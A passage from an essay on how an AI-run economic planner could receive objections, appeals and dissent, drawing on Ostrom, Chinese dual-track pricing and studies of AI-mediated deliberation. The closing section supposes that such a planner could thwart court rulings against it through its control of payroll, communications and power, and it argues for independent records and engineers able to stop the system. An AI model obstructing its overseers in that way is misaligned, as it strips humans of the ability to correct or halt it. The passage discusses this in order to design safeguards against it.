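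The method produces a total but no reasons, and a manager who describes a jammed press in detail may identify herself. Anonymity also makes it safer to file false complaints. An anonymous system can still limit objections by checking who has objected but not what they wrote, as a polling station keeps a register of voters but leaves the ballots unmarked. Secrecy makes it harder to buy votes, because the buyer can't check how the seller voted.

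In an appeal, by contrast, the objector usually gives a name and a reason, and the planner has to answer. Suppose B appeals against an allocation of 40 tonnes, saying it has a new method. The reviewer can ask for a trial run, and if B is right, the planner can correct its figure for B's productivity in every later calculation. But a reviewer who sees only the planner's records will find a productivity of 60 and reject the appeal, so appeals depend on someone outside the planner being able to measure what the objector claims.

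Statistical offices could let dissent through if the planner could not dismiss their staff or edit their figures. China had purged many of its statisticians two years before the Great Leap Forward famine began, and Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, depended for data on the ministries it was supposed to check. An AI planner's auditors would need their own sensors and surveys for at least a sample of workplaces.

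### Departing from the plan

People sometimes object most clearly by doing something else and showing that it works. A planner could let some regions or firms follow their own rules for a few years, choosing them by lottery from the applicants so that it can fairly compare the winners with the losers. With few regions, the comparison will be imprecise. If output varies by 10 per cent between regions for unrelated reasons, and ten follow their own rules while ten keep the planner's, chance alone will often produce a difference of four or five percentage points.

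The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied places where people had made their own rules for sharing water, fish and forests. She called such arrangements polycentric when they had many decision-making centres, each with real independence within a wider system. In Valencia, Spain, farmers who share irrigation canals elect their own officials, and a water court meets every week to settle disputes. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to let users help change the rules, keep monitors answerable to the users, start with small penalties, and settle conflicts cheaply. Higher authorities also had to respect people's right to organise.

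An AI planner could adopt this polycentric structure by fixing the total water each district receives and letting the district divide it. Farmers would see at once if a neighbour took too much, and a district that found a better rule could show it to others. But a powerful family may dominate a district, and a district can harm people downstream who have no vote in it. Polycentric government therefore needs a higher authority that can hear complaints across district boundaries.

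China tried a different approach in the 1980s with dual-track pricing. State enterprises had to deliver a quota at the plan price but could sell any output beyond it on a market. In 1985 the government stopped limiting how far market prices could rise above the plan price.

In the steel example, a planner could keep its allocation of 60 tonnes for A and 40 for B but let them trade. Once B's productivity rises to 90, B can buy 15 tonnes from A at 35 a tonne. A receives 525 for steel worth 412.5 to it, while B pays 525 for steel worth 637.5 to it. Each gains 112.5, and together they recover the 225 lost under the old plan. The planner also sees steel trading at 35 when its own shadow price is 20, a clear sign that some of its data are wrong.

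The gap between the two prices also rewarded corruption. Anyone who could get steel at 20 and resell it at 35 made 15 a tonne without producing anything. Chinese officials did this on a large scale, and anger at their profiteering contributed to the protests of 1989. Enterprises also had a reason to neglect their quotas and sell more on the market, so the arrangement worked only if the state enforced the quotas. As output grew, the market took a larger share of trade, and by the mid-1990s it had mostly replaced the plan for industrial goods.

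### Disputes about what the plan is for

Giving B's ambulances one and a half times the weight of A's products changes the best split of the steel. With equal weights, the VCG rule charges each workshop 200, and reporting truthfully is each workshop's best strategy. With the higher weight for B, an adjusted version of the rule charges each workshop 192, and reporting truthfully is still best. Every choice of weights has its own set of payments that make truthful reporting the best strategy, so the payments can't show which weights are right.

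The planner also can't settle the weights by asking people to bid for the ones they prefer. The bids would depend on how much money each person has, and people often disagree about how money should be distributed in the first place. Giving everyone equal voice credits avoids that problem, but someone still has to decide who receives credits and that all credits count the same. People have to settle these questions through a procedure they are willing to accept.

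The allocation of donated kidneys in the United States caused a dispute of this kind. In the early 2000s the system took into account how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect. Critics questioned whether it was fair to old people and recognised urgent cases. After repeated public consultations, a new algorithm weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. But the process took 20 years, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026).

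Citizens' assemblies are quicker. They bring together randomly selected people to study a question and make recommendations. Forty residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends in 2026 discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) notes that assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, and proposes using AI to summarise and moderate much larger discussions while leaving the judgements to people.

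*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of AI in this role, the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election, then shows the group the leading statements and lets the members choose. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

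The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were randomly chosen participants rather than professionals, and they received training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. As members moved towards a common position, the margin between the two sides of an issue widened by about eight percentage points on average. It did not change when people only read one another's opinions. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29 per cent of the members. The first statements gave minority views a weight of 0.29, and the criticisms raised it to 0.36 in the revised statements.

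A virtual assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, gave similar results. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. But the participants had no power to decide anything, and the system did not check facts. People may also be more willing to endorse a statement about prisons than to accept a dam in their own valley.

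A planner that records only a group's final opinions may never learn how far apart people were before the discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that the distance between a group's two most extreme opinions shrank by 0.56 points in discussion when an AI system had first helped people reflect, and by 0.45 and 0.37 points in the two comparison conditions. The planner should therefore collect opinions before the discussion as well as after, and publish a separate statement from anyone who still disagrees.

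Summaries can lose minority views too. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising up to 1,000 opinions at a time. On a question about tariffs, the summaries scored up to 0.08 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well they represented people who thought their own view was unusual. Scores for randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 or 0.002. A program trained on human ratings gave the scores, and it agreed only moderately with people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

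A planner that replaced the assembly with AI agents playing citizens would miss many of the objections that an assembly is meant to find. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from real assemblies. The agents were as polite and well reasoned as people, but began with only about a third as much diversity of opinion. Their views also spread further apart during discussion, whereas people's usually move closer together. Instructing the agents to play different characters did not make them behave like human groups.

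### What a planner should not allow

Noncompliance can carry information and still do harm. Suppose B would have to pay 250 to clean its waste, and dumping it in the river costs people downstream 300. If B keeps dumping despite a fine of 200, the planner learns that cleaning costs more than 200. The planner should still stop the dumping, and a fine of 300 would be enough.

Widespread tax evasion in one trade may mean that the tax is too high, or only that customers pay in cash. Either way, honest taxpayers have to make up the difference. Hoarding shows that people don't trust the next delivery, but it also makes the shortage worse. If ten workshops need 10 tonnes of steel each and three of them take 15, the other seven must share 55 tonnes instead of 70. The planner should make deliveries more reliable and also take back the extra steel, once it has checked that the steel is there.

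A planner can protect everyone who says an order is wrong while still requiring them to carry it out. It can also get more information by reducing, but not removing, the penalty for people who report their own breach before anyone finds it.

Whether to suspend an order during an appeal depends on whether the planner could undo the order later. If B accepts 40 tonnes this month and wins its appeal, the planner can send more next month, but it cannot restore a valley flooded by a dam. Suppose delaying a dam costs 10 a month, building it wrongly would cause a loss of 1,000, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the objectors are right. The expected loss from going ahead is 50, so a review certain to show whether they are right would justify a delay of up to five months. The rules could keep opponents from delaying every project indefinitely by allowing only one appeal on each ground unless new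 evidence appears.

None of this helps if the planner can ignore what it hears. When Peng Dehuai warned of famine in 1959, Mao could dismiss him, and no independent body could order an inspection of the granaries or a cut in the quotas. An outside body, such as a court or an elected legislature, needs the power to inspect the planner's data and program, require new measurements, suspend its orders and demand a public answer. The people affected must be able to bring a case themselves, without permission from the manager or official they are complaining about. In a firm, a regulator or a union with legal rights could fill part of this role.

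The planner must not choose the judges or control their pay. Even then, an AI planner that runs the payroll, communications and electricity supply could make rulings against it impossible to carry out. The court would need records it can read without the planner's help, and engineers who can change or stop the system on the court's orders.
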